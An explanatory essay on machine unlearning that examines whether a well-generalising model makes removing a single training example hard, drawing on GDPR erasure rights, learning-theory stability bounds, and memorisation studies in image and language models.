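# Whether good generalisation makes it hard to remove a single training example from a large model

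## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model. For example, a private person might ask a company to remove a web page about them from a language model trained on billions of pages. The company can easily delete the page from its stored training data, but removing it from the model is harder because the model doesn't store the page as a file. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and every page in the training data helped set them.

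According to one argument, a model that works well on text it has never seen must have learned general patterns, so no single training example can matter much to it. The weights would then contain nothing that an engineer could find and remove, which makes removing the example seem hopeless. The same premise also supports the opposite conclusion, because if the example hardly mattered, the model may already be very close to what it would have been without it.

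Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. In February 2026 the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, described this as one of the most frequently exercised rights in the regulation. How far the right applies to trained models is disputed. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Juliussen and colleagues think Article 17 supports a demand for full retraining, while the French authority, CNIL, holds that a company may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. Copyright is another reason to remove training examples, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their content. Developers also have reason to remove mislabelled or outdated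 examples, which can make a model's predictions worse.

### Training and generalisation

Training starts from random weights. The developer feeds the model a small batch of examples, measures its prediction error, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, then repeats this with the next batch. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. If it gave that token a probability of 1, the loss is zero; if it gave a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

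A model generalises when it also predicts well on examples outside its training data. The generalisation gap is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) splits a language model's expected loss on new text into the unpredictability of the text itself, the model's failure to fit its training data, and this gap. When training passes over the data only about once, as is common for large language models, the gap tends to be extremely small compared with the other two. The proven limits on the gap are much looser than the gaps observed in practice. In the typical case that Finzi and colleagues work through, their guarantee allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token for a compressed version of the model, when the training loss is only about 2.

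A small gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data is different from a low loss on new data. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) reports an experiment on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, in which language models were given increasing amounts of preceding text to predict from. Over much of the range, both losses fell while the gap grew, so the models got better at predicting new stories but generalised worse as measured by the gap. The argument about removal relies on the gap because it compares examples inside the training data with examples outside it. But the gap is an average over a great many examples, so it can be tiny even when one page among billions has a large effect.

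### What counts as removal

Removing a training example means changing the existing model so that it matches the retrained model, which is produced by running the same training procedure on the data without that example. In the literature, this is often called unlearning and sometimes untraining.

Two training runs on identical data end with different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random, and processors working in parallel may finish in an unpredictable order. Retraining therefore defines a probability distribution over possible models, so matching a retrained model cannot mean arriving at one particular set of weights. For removal to be exact, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require that training on an example and then removing it yield the same distribution of models as never having trained on it. They add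 that models trained on different data can have the same weights.

The second of those observations is a problem for anyone inspecting a finished model. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report for the EDPB, notes that training sets with no example in common can produce models with similar weights, so a close match in weights does not establish which data a model was trained on. Comparing behaviour is no more reliable. According to Xu and colleagues, exact removal requires equal distributions, and agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish that.

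Approximate removal asks only that the two distributions be close. The usual definition, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work by Neel and colleagues, borrows its form from differential privacy, a guarantee that any one record barely changes the outcome of training. Write A for the training procedure, D for the data, z for the page, and U for the model that the removal method produces. For every set R of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

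P( A(D∖z) ∈ R ) ≤ e^ε · P( U ∈ R ) + δ

P( U ∈ R ) ≤ e^ε · P( A(D∖z) ∈ R ) + δ

Approximate removal requires that, for any group of possible models, removal and retraining are nearly equally likely to produce a model in that group. Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta adds a small allowance. Suppose epsilon is 0.1 and delta is zero. If retraining produces a model in some group 20% of the time, removal must do so between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. If epsilon and delta are both zero, the two probabilities must be equal, and approximate removal becomes exact.

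### A page's effect and the knowledge it carries

The person in the opening case may instead want a model with no knowledge of what the page contained. Triantafillou and colleagues use a picture to distinguish the two aims. A model has trained on a collection of shapes and predicts all of them correctly, and the request covers two circles and one star. A model retrained without those three still gets the two circles right, because it has learned about circles from the several others that remain. It gets the star wrong, because few other stars are left. Removing the knowledge behind the request would mean matching a model trained without any circles or stars, and in the picture that model gets all three wrong.

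A correct answer about a removed page is not evidence that removal failed. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that if the developer picks the examples to delete at random, the retrained model's expected loss on them equals its expected loss on new data, since it has seen neither. A method that drives accuracy on such examples to zero has therefore gone further than retraining without them would. But the proof assumes random choice, and people who ask for erasure do not form a random sample. A page about a private person may well be the only page of its kind.

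*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model might still be able to draw something like Spiderman even if every copyrighted picture of him were removed from its training data. Facts about private people can survive removal in the same way. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators, gives the example of two sentences, one saying that Lucy will visit John's house on Saturday and the other that the house is in Washington. Together they reveal that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, although neither sentence states this.

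Two further terms describe how removing an example affects a model's predictions. An example's self-influence is how much training on it changes the prediction on that same example, and its cross-influence is how much it changes predictions on others. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, removing an example with little of either leaves the model unchanged. If only self-influence is high, the model predicts that example less well but its other predictions stay the same. If both are high, its predictions on other examples also get worse.

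### The argument in three steps

With these terms in place, the case against removal runs:

1. A model that generalises well depends only weakly on each of its training examples.
2. What depends only weakly on an example holds no separable trace of it.
3. Exact removal of a single example from such a model is therefore hard.

The argument combines several lines of work. Its first step comes from learning theory, which links a small generalisation gap to stability, a limit on how much one example can change the outcome of training.

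People who study removal often claim something like the second step. Bogen and colleagues write that nobody can cleanly identify and delete a specific training example in a model's weights, and Gray and Smith report that experts described the information in a model as "tangled up". But Bogen and colleagues base their claim on the difficulty of interpreting weights, which would be just as true of a model that generalised badly. Bourtoule and colleagues give four reasons why removal is difficult, none of which is good generalisation: researchers know little about how each example affects a model, training involves chance, each update builds on all the earlier ones, and many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well.

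The closest published work to the whole argument is *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026). Chang and Khanna analyse a common type of removal method, which lowers the loss on the data to keep while raising it on the data to remove. For a small two-layer image network, they prove that this works less readily when the examples share a strong common signal than when the network has had to memorise noise. They explain that when the signal is strong, trying to forget one example disturbs many others. This is close to the claim that good generalisation obstructs removal, but they judge success by whether the weights leave the neighbourhood of the original solution, rather than by whether the result matches a retrained model. If the retrained model would lie close to the original, remaining in that neighbourhood could be the right result. None of the works named here sets out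 all three steps as one argument.

Each step leaves something unspecified. Step 1 does not make clear what depends weakly on the example. It could be the weights, the predictions, or the distribution of models that training might have produced. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

Step 2 infers that an example's effect cannot be separated out because it is small, but a plain average shows that a small effect can be separable. Suppose a million numbers have an average of 5, and one of them is 11. The average depends very weakly on that number, and nobody could tell from the 5 that an 11 went into it. Yet anyone who knows the number and the count can remove it exactly. They can multiply 5 by a million, subtract 11, and divide by 999,999 to get about 4.999994. A neural network does not simply average its examples, so this calculation does not carry over to language models.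 The example does show that weak dependence alone cannot make removal hard. Any difficulty must come partly from how training combines examples or from what the developer has kept.

### What "hard" could mean

The conclusion also changes with the meaning of its last word, which has at least four readings.

"Hard" may mean expensive. A developer who still has the data and the training procedure can always, in principle, retrain without the example, which is exact removal by definition. But this takes a full training run, which is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, observe that researchers normally estimate the effect of a single example, because even measuring it takes two full pre-training runs that differ in one row of one batch. However, retraining costs the same whether the model generalises well or badly, so on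 this reading the first two steps of the argument contribute little to its conclusion.

A removal method can also lack information it needs. In the example of the average, someone who knew the 5 and the 11 but not the count could not finish the calculation. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies model-only removal, in which the method receives only the trained model and the examples to remove. It finds that such a method may need information that ordinary training discards.

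Removing data can also damage a model's other abilities. The experts at Gray and Smith's roundtable warned that removing dangerous information about bioweapons may make a model worse at science in general, or even at writing essays. Grasshoff and colleagues similarly describe how performance can fall steeply as a method removes more data. Both observations concern whole subjects or large amounts of data, so they don't show what happens when a request covers only one page.

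Finally, removal may be impossible to check. A common test is the membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in its training data. If the attack does no better than chance after removal, the tester counts the removal as a success. Shrishak objects that a well-developed model resists the attack from the start, so the test would give the same result if the developer had done nothing. Here good generalisation does bear directly on the difficulty. Grasshoff and colleagues say that no standard method of verification exists, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes the fundamental limits of removal as largely unknown. Bourtoule and colleagues look for proof in the training procedure instead. A developer who can demonstrate that the final model came from a run without the example does not need to search the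 weights for traces of it.

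## How generalisation is tied to the effect of one example

The first step of the argument is that a model that generalises well depends only weakly on each of its training examples. Learning theory supports a version of this, because the expected generalisation gap equals an average of the effects that single examples have on the model. But since it is an average, a small gap does not imply that every example has a small effect.

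### The gap as an average of single effects

Suppose a developer draws n training examples, z₁ to zₙ, independently from one distribution, for instance by picking web pages at random from a very large pool. As before, D is the training data and A(D) is the trained model. Let ℓ(A(D), z) be the model's loss on an example z. The developer then draws one more example, z′, in the same way. Let Dᵢ be D with zᵢ replaced by z′, and let E be the average over all these draws and any randomness in training.

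The expected training loss averages over the examples that the model trained on:

E[training loss] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ ℓ(A(D), zᵢ) ]

The expected loss on new data is the loss on z′, which the model has not seen:

E[new loss] = E[ ℓ(A(D), z′) ]

The next line swaps the names of zᵢ and z′:

E[ ℓ(A(D), z′) ] = E[ ℓ(A(Dᵢ), zᵢ) ]

On the left, the model trains on zᵢ and faces z′ as a test. On the right, it trains on z′ and faces zᵢ. Both examples come from the same distribution, and neither depends on the other or on the rest of the data, so the two sides have the same average. This is where the proof needs independent draws. Subtracting the first line from the second, and using the third for every i, gives

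E[gap] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ ℓ(A(Dᵢ), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(D), zᵢ) ]

Each term on the right is an example's self-influence, measured as the rise in loss on that example when a fresh one replaces it in the training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved the identity for deterministic training procedures that ignore the order of the data. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, extended the proof to randomised training.

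Real web pages are not independent draws, since many have copies elsewhere. If a page and its copy are both in the training data, replacing the page leaves the copy, and the model still trains on the text. A fresh page usually has no copy in the training data, so the two pages are not interchangeable, and the generalisation gap no longer equals the average effect of replacing one page.

Removal differs slightly from replacement because it leaves n − 1 examples. Another part of Bousquet and Elisseeff's lemma covers this case. If the developer removes each example in turn, retrains, and measures the loss on the removed example, the average matches the expected loss on new data of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The average self-influence under removal is therefore the generalisation gap plus the increase in expected loss on new data from training on one fewer example. This increase is usually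 tiny when the training set is large.

### Two models with the same gap

The sample mean is a model simple enough to check by hand. It is the mean of n training numbers, and its loss on a number z is (z − mean)². Suppose the numbers have variance σ². A new number differs from the sample mean because of its own spread, σ², and the error in the mean, σ²/n, so its expected loss is σ² + σ²/n. A training number has pulled the mean towards itself, which lowers its expected loss to σ² − σ²/n. The gap between these losses is 2σ²/n. With 100 numbers and a variance of 1, the expected losses are 1.01 and 0.99, and the gap is 0.02.

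Replacing a number gives the same result. The original number's loss averages 0.99 while it is in the training data and 1.01 after a fresh number replaces it, because the model is then no longer trained on it.

The effect varies greatly between numbers. If a training number is a distance d from the true mean, replacing it raises its loss by d²(2/n − 1/n²) + σ²/n² on average. This increase is 0.0001 for a number exactly at the true mean and about 0.5, or 25 times the overall average, for one five standard deviations away.

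A much worse model repeats the first training number and ignores the other 99. Its loss on the first number is zero. On each of the other 99, and on any new number, its loss averages 2σ², which is 2. The training loss is therefore 1.98 and the loss on new data is 2, so the gap is again 0.02. Replacing the first number changes this model completely, while replacing any other has no effect. A model with a small gap can therefore depend entirely on one example. It can also predict poorly, since this model's loss on new numbers is nearly twice that of the sample mean.

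A small generalisation gap can limit how many examples have a large effect. When training finds the exact minimum of the total training loss, removing an example can never lower the loss on that example, so no negative effects cancel the positive ones in the average. If removing an example raises the loss on it by 0.02 on average, the rise can be 1 or more for at most 2% of the examples. Large networks do not generally reach an exact minimum, so some cancellation is possible for them.

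### Uniform and average stability

To get from an average to every example, theorists use a stronger condition. Bousquet and Elisseeff call a training procedure uniformly stable with constant β if, for every possible training set, every example zᵢ in it and every test example z,

| ℓ(A(D), z) − ℓ(A(D∖zᵢ), z) | ≤ β

Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it can change the loss by at most 2β. By the identity, the expected gap is then at most 2β as well. Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove a limit for a single training set. If the loss never exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − p the gap is at most

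2β + (4nβ + M) √( ln(1/p) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and β equal to 1/n, the gap is below about 0.06 with 95% probability. If β is instead 1/√n, the formula gives a limit of about 4.9, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, define a much weaker condition, average stability. When a fresh example replaces a training example, the loss on the replaced example changes. Average stability requires only that this change be small when averaged over all examples and all draws of the data. By the identity, that average equals the expected gap, so average stability is equivalent to a small expected gap.

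Uniform stability implies a small expected gap, and a small expected gap implies average stability but not uniform stability. The model that repeats its first training number has average stability but violates uniform stability by the largest possible amount.

More useful procedures can also lack uniform stability. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Bousquet and Elisseeff report that removing one of n training examples changes its answer on a random new input with probability at most 1/n. But the answer at the removed example's location can flip, so the classifier has no useful uniform stability. It normally makes no errors on its training data, so its average self-influence equals its error rate on new data, while its average cross-influence is tiny. The identity measures only self-influence, and a model can have a lot of one kind of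 influence with very little of the other.

β also depends on the choice of loss. If the loss counts errors, a single flipped answer changes it from 0 to 1, so β can only be 0 or 1. A β of 0 means the procedure returns the same model whatever the data. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by computing the loss from the classifier's numerical output before it becomes a label.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that a problem is learnable exactly when, under a suitable definition of stability, some stable procedure comes close to minimising the training loss on it. This seems to support the first step more directly, but it guarantees only that such a procedure exists for every learnable problem. It does not establish that the procedure a developer uses to train a large network is uniformly stable.

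### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Hardt and colleagues studied that question for stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch training described earlier. Their definition of uniform stability compares the losses of models trained with and without one example replaced by another, after averaging over the random choices made in training.

Their proof follows two training runs that start from the same weights and make the same random choices, on data that differ in one example. At each step, a run picks one of the n examples. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick the same one. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the steps are small enough, this update cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, the runs pick the example on which they differ. If the slope of the loss never exceeds L, each run then moves by at most the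 step size times L, so the distance between them grows by at most twice that. Adding up these expected increases over all T steps, with step sizes α₁ to α_T, gives

expected distance between the weights ≤ (2L/n) Σₜ αₜ

expected difference in loss on any example ≤ (2L²/n) Σₜ αₜ

The steps are small enough if none exceeds 2/s, where s is the maximum rate at which the slope can change. Suppose L is 1 and every step size is 0.01. The bound on the loss is then 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten, however many examples there are. With a constant step size, more data does not tighten the bound unless the developer makes fewer passes. If the loss also curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ, each shared update brings the two runs closer together, and the bound becomes 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts.

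Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which Hardt and colleagues require a loss between 0 and 1 and a step size of at most c/t at step t, where c is a constant. The bound then grows roughly as T^(sc/(sc+1))/n. For a million steps on a million examples, with s, c and L all equal to 1, the bound is about 0.003. If c is 9 instead, it is about 0.37, which is weak for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The step size schedule is also restrictive, because by step 1,000 the step size can be at most c/1,000.

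The proof for networks relies on a run usually taking many steps before it reaches the example that differs, by which time the steps have become small. Gradient descent on the full dataset uses that example from the first step, and Hardt and colleagues argue that it is not uniformly stable when the loss is non-convex. They left open the effect of momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update into the next. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) argues that training with momentum is stable too.

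Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' weights grew more slowly than linearly with the number of training steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It also tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap. The weights could drift apart much faster when the differing example came at the start of training, most clearly in AlexNet, an image network. An example's effect on the weights can therefore depend on when it is used in training.

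Small changes in the weights are sufficient for stability in this theory, but Hardt and colleagues stress that they are not necessary. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction, and therefore the loss on every example, unchanged. A small generalisation gap therefore does not limit how far the weights move, because the gap depends only on the loss.

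Uniform stability also does not settle whether the distribution of possible models changes when one training example is replaced. Computing a sample mean involves no chance, so replacing one of the numbers with a different one always yields a different mean. The distributions before and after do not overlap at all, although the loss barely changes. It is also possible for the distribution to depend only weakly on each example while the finished model depends entirely on one. For example, a procedure could pick one of its n training numbers at random and output that number as its model. Replacing a number affects the outcome only if the procedure picks it, which has probability 1/n. If the loss never exceeds M, the procedure is uniformly stable in Hardt and colleagues' sense, with a constant of M/n, yet every model it produces is an exact copy of a training example. Some removal methods rely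 on total variation stability, which directly limits the change in the distribution.

### Fitting the data perfectly and seeing it once

In everyday use, "generalises well" often means that a model does well on new data, but such a model can still have a sizeable gap. For example, an image classifier that labels all of its 50,000 training pictures correctly and gets 5% of new pictures wrong has a gap in error rate of 5 percentage points. By the identity, if each training picture in turn were replaced with a new one and the model retrained, the model would be expected to mislabel about 2,500 of the replaced pictures. It labels those pictures correctly only when they are in its training data.

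Litman and Guo (2026) note in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* that a network with more weights than training examples can memorise arbitrary labels, even pure noise, but the same training procedure usually generalises on real data. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theory does not cover this success, because they conclude that a procedure that simply minimises training error cannot be stable in their sense, and that a stable one must accept a significant number of training errors.

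If a language model instead sees most of its text only once, a page is new to it just before it trains on that page, so its loss at that point is a fair sample of its loss on new text. Any gap between its loss on the training pages and its loss on new text at the end of training must therefore come from the lasting effect of each update on the page that produced it. Finzi and colleagues describe this gap as extremely small. If the pages are close to independent draws, the average self-influence is therefore extremely small too.

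Even then, with so many pages, some could be exceptions. Suppose the gap is 0.001 nats per token and the training data consist of a billion pages of equal length. Every page could have a self-influence of 0.001 nats per token. But the gap would be the same if a million pages each had a self-influence of 1 nat per token and the rest had none. Memorisation of rare examples could produce the second pattern. The first step of the argument is therefore best supported for a typical page in a model trained in a single pass, and only for the model's loss on that page.

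### What recent theory adds for deep networks

For very wide networks, theory can give the effect of removing each example exactly. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, study networks so wide that they behave like kernel methods, a simpler class of models whose predictions have an explicit formula. With squared loss, the error on an example after retraining without it is

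(label − prediction of the full model) / (1 − aᵢ)

where aᵢ measures how strongly the full model's prediction on an example responds to that example's own label. No retraining is necessary, though computing aᵢ takes the other training inputs as well as the finished model. For the mean of 100 numbers, aᵢ is 1/100, so removing a number increases its distance from the mean by a factor of 100/99. When aᵢ is close to 1, the model fits the example almost entirely because of its own label, and removal can turn a tiny error into a large one. Bachmann and colleagues find that the average of these leave-one-out errors predicts how well such networks generalise, including networks trained on random labels.

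Litman and Guo aim to cover ordinary deep networks, whose internal features change during training. They object that the older stability bounds need a limit on the slope of the loss everywhere, which is not available for non-convex losses. They prove the replacement identity again for any architecture, then try to estimate its right-hand side from a single training run. They slightly reduce an example's weight in the training loss, rather than deleting the example, and calculate how the final loss on it would respond. The average response over all examples estimates the gap.

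However, deleting an example means reducing its weight to zero, while the estimate extrapolates from the first small reduction. It is exact only if the loss changes linearly with the weight. Litman and Guo write the remaining error as an integral, but the formula alone does not guarantee that this error is small. The calculation also treats training as a continuous flow rather than a series of separate steps.

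Their theory also suggests why the peculiarities of one example might have little effect on other predictions. Patterns that many examples share push the model in the same direction step after step, so their effect accumulates, while noise in individual examples pushes in varying directions and largely cancels out. This resembles the first step of the argument, but Litman and Guo partly assume weak dependence on single examples rather than deriving it from good generalisation. To prove that the systematic effect of noise shrinks as the dataset grows, they assume that replacing two examples changes the relevant part of the gradient by an amount proportional to 1/n.

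Some of Litman and Guo's results also require each batch to be independent of everything the model has trained on so far. This suits a model that sees its text once, but repeated passes break the condition, and they then need an extra term to account for the dependence. Their main experiments test a new training method based on the theory. For the largest model, they fine-tuned a language model with half a billion weights on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences between answers, after swapping 30% of the preferences. The method improved accuracy on clean preferences from 0.566 to 0.641. This supports the idea that training can suppress noise spread over many examples, but it does not measure the effect of deleting any one of them.

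## Rare examples on which a well-generalising model depends

The main objection to the first step of the argument is that a model may have to depend heavily on some training examples to predict well. If the training data contain only one photograph of a certain kind of bird, the model can learn about that kind only from that photograph. Each example like this is unusual, but together they can make up a large share of a dataset.

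### The memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines a score for how much a classifier's correct answer on a training example depends on having trained on it. For an example z with input x and label y,

mem(z) = P( A(D) gives x the label y ) − P( A(D∖z) gives x the label y )

The probabilities are taken over the random choices made in training. The score is a form of self-influence based on whether answers are correct instead of on loss.

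Suppose a developer trains many classifiers, some with an ordinary photograph of a cat and some without it. If 99% of the models trained on the photograph label it correctly, and 98% of the others do, its memorisation score is 0.01. The data also include a photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat". If 95% of the models trained on it answer "cat", but only 2% of the others do, its score is 0.93. Feldman regards a label as memorised if its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The score measures only memorisation of the label, so a high score does not mean that the model could reproduce the picture.

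By the replacement identity, the average score is roughly the expected gap in error rate.

### Why accurate prediction can require memorisation

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species of bird seen from one angle. Some are common, but a long tail of them are so rare that the training data contain only one example of each, or none. A lone example of this kind is called a singleton. If the learner cannot infer a singleton's label from the rest of the data, it can get the label right only by memorising it.

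Memorising a subpopulation's only training example helps on new data if the subpopulation recurs often enough. With n training examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all data will often appear exactly once, and it will turn up in new data at the same rate. A far rarer subpopulation may also appear once by luck, but it will almost never turn up again. The learner cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so it must memorise both kinds of example to predict well on the subpopulations that recur.

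Feldman turns this into a lower limit on a learner's expected error:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the share of new data that a subpopulation can be expected to supply, given that exactly one training example came from it. If α is a subpopulation's share of the data, and E averages over the shares that a subpopulation might have, then

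τ = E[ α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ] / E[ α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ]

For example, a training set might contain 1,000 images with two possible labels, where the label of one subpopulation reveals nothing about any other. Half of all images come from 500 subpopulations that each make up one in a thousand images, and the other half come from 500,000 subpopulations that each make up one in a million. On average, the training set then contains about 184 singletons (images that are the only one from their subpopulation) from the larger subpopulations and about 500 from the smaller ones.

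The 184 larger subpopulations make up 18.4% of new images. A learner that guesses their labels is wrong half the time, which adds 9.2 percentage points to its error. Guessing on the 500 smaller ones adds only 0.025 points, so memorising their labels barely reduces error. But the learner cannot distinguish which of its 684 singletons come from the larger subpopulations.

This result depends on the assumed frequencies of the subpopulations. If the larger half of the data came instead from 25 subpopulations, each with a one-in-fifty share, each would have about 20 training examples. Practically all singletons would then come from the tiny subpopulations, and ignoring them would barely increase the error. Feldman proves that this holds in general when no subpopulations have shares near 1/n.

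Feldman argues that real image and text data have rare subpopulations, because subpopulation frequencies often resemble a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only examples from their subpopulations. The best achievable error for a ten-class classifier is then about 15%, and a classifier that fails to fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

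The theory also assumes that a model's answer on a training example carries over to the rest of that example's subpopulation. If it didn't, a developer could change the model's answers on the exact training images without affecting its accuracy on new images. Feldman shows that the assumption holds for some simple classifiers and considers it likely for deep networks.

When a subpopulation has only one training example, that example's label is usually the best available evidence about the subpopulation, so it is worth memorising even though such labels are occasionally wrong. In a well-represented subpopulation, the other examples make a wrong label detectable, and memorising it can do harm.

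This counts against the first step if "generalises well" means predicting new data accurately. It counts less if the phrase means having a small generalisation gap, because a small gap implies a low average score, and then few examples can have high scores.

### Thousands of retrained image classifiers

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory by training many models, each on a random 70% of the data. Any given example was missing from the training data of about 30% of the models, so Feldman and Zhang could score every example using the same set of models. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs to estimate the scores of 50,000 examples to within about 0.1.

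They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, and MNIST, which has handwritten digits. According to their error formula, the typical error of a score from 2,000 models is at most about 0.05. But they trained each model on only 70% of the data. A rare example has fewer similar examples in that subset than in the full dataset, so its score might be lower for models trained on all the data.

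About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but the high-scoring images included outliers and mislabelled pictures, which, according to the theory, should not help on new data.

Pairs of training and test images give better evidence about single examples. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that each raised the accuracy on some test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has many examples. The ImageNet pairs included 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these each depended this strongly on only one training image.

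They then removed the training images in these pairs from CIFAR-100 and retrained. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

Some of these pairs result from how the data was collected. When the effect exceeded 40 points, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of these smaller effects were between pictures that looked alike but came from different sources.

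Feldman and Zhang also tried a method on CIFAR-100 that needed less computation. They trained one network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. With this method, 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorisation evidently happened in the earlier layers, so retraining only the last layer without an example would probably leave most of that example's effect in place.

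In *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) write that useful and useless memorised examples both have high self-influence, but only the useful ones have high cross-influence on at least one test example. They also distinguish memorisation from overfitting, the stage of training at which predictions on new data start to get worse. Memorisation usually begins earlier, so stopping training before a model overfits does not necessarily prevent memorisation.

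### Memorisation in text

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) found a similar pattern in text classifiers based on a small language model. They estimated each example's self-influence with an influence function, a formula that avoids retraining. Among sentences labelled as positive or negative, those with the highest scores tended to be atypical. In the negative sentences, for instance, positive phrases made up 35.8% of the phrases in the top-scoring tenth, compared with 23.2% overall. Removing the top-scoring 30% of training sentences and retraining lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%.

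In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) extended the score to models that predict the next token. They replaced the probability of a correct label with the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models with about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents.

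In a collection of news articles, an announcement written in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. A recipe scored 0.58 and a report about a suspended Texas student 0.28. Two nearly identical notices about stock options scored only about 0.036, because the models could learn the wording of one from the many others like it. The number of documents declined exponentially at high scores. The hardest texts, many of them badly formatted, also had low scores, because the models predicted them poorly even after training on them.

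The sizes of these scores probably do not apply to today's large models. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes over the data, and the models began to overfit after about five. On the news articles, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in new ones. This gap is much smaller for large language models trained on most text only once, so their average score must be much lower. The ranking of documents, with unusual text at the top and near-copies at the bottom, is more likely to still apply. Zhang and colleagues call their measure *counterfactual memorisation*, and it remains in use. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) repeats the definition for language models.

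Evidence from the largest models is mostly about whether training text can be extracted, rather than how removing an example changes the model. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) cites an estimate by Nasr and colleagues that an attacker could extract at least 0.852% of the data used to train the 2023 version of ChatGPT, including personal addresses. This confirms that large models store some text, but text that appears many times is easier to extract, and removing one copy of it might change nothing.

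### What accurate learners must retain

Feldman's theory concerns labels. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) ask how much information about whole training examples a model must contain. They measure this as the number of bits the model gives an observer who already knows the data distribution, so anything the observer learns from the model is specific to the training data.

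The proofs cover two types of problem. In one, every example is a string of d bits that belongs to a cluster. Each cluster fixes a few of the positions, and the other positions are random. The learner has to identify the cluster of a new string. If it has many examples from a cluster, it can find the positions that always agree and discard the rest. But it can't tell the fixed positions from the random ones using a single example, so it has to retain information about both.

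The other problem is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own random string of d bits. A training example shows the string up to a random point, and the test asks for the next bit after a different random point. Consider a version without noise, with one subpopulation and one training example. A learner whose error is within ε of the best achievable must then retain at least

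(d + 1)/2 · (1 − h(2ε)) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a string of 1,000 bits and an ε of 0.01, this is about 430 bits, while the average training example contains about 500.

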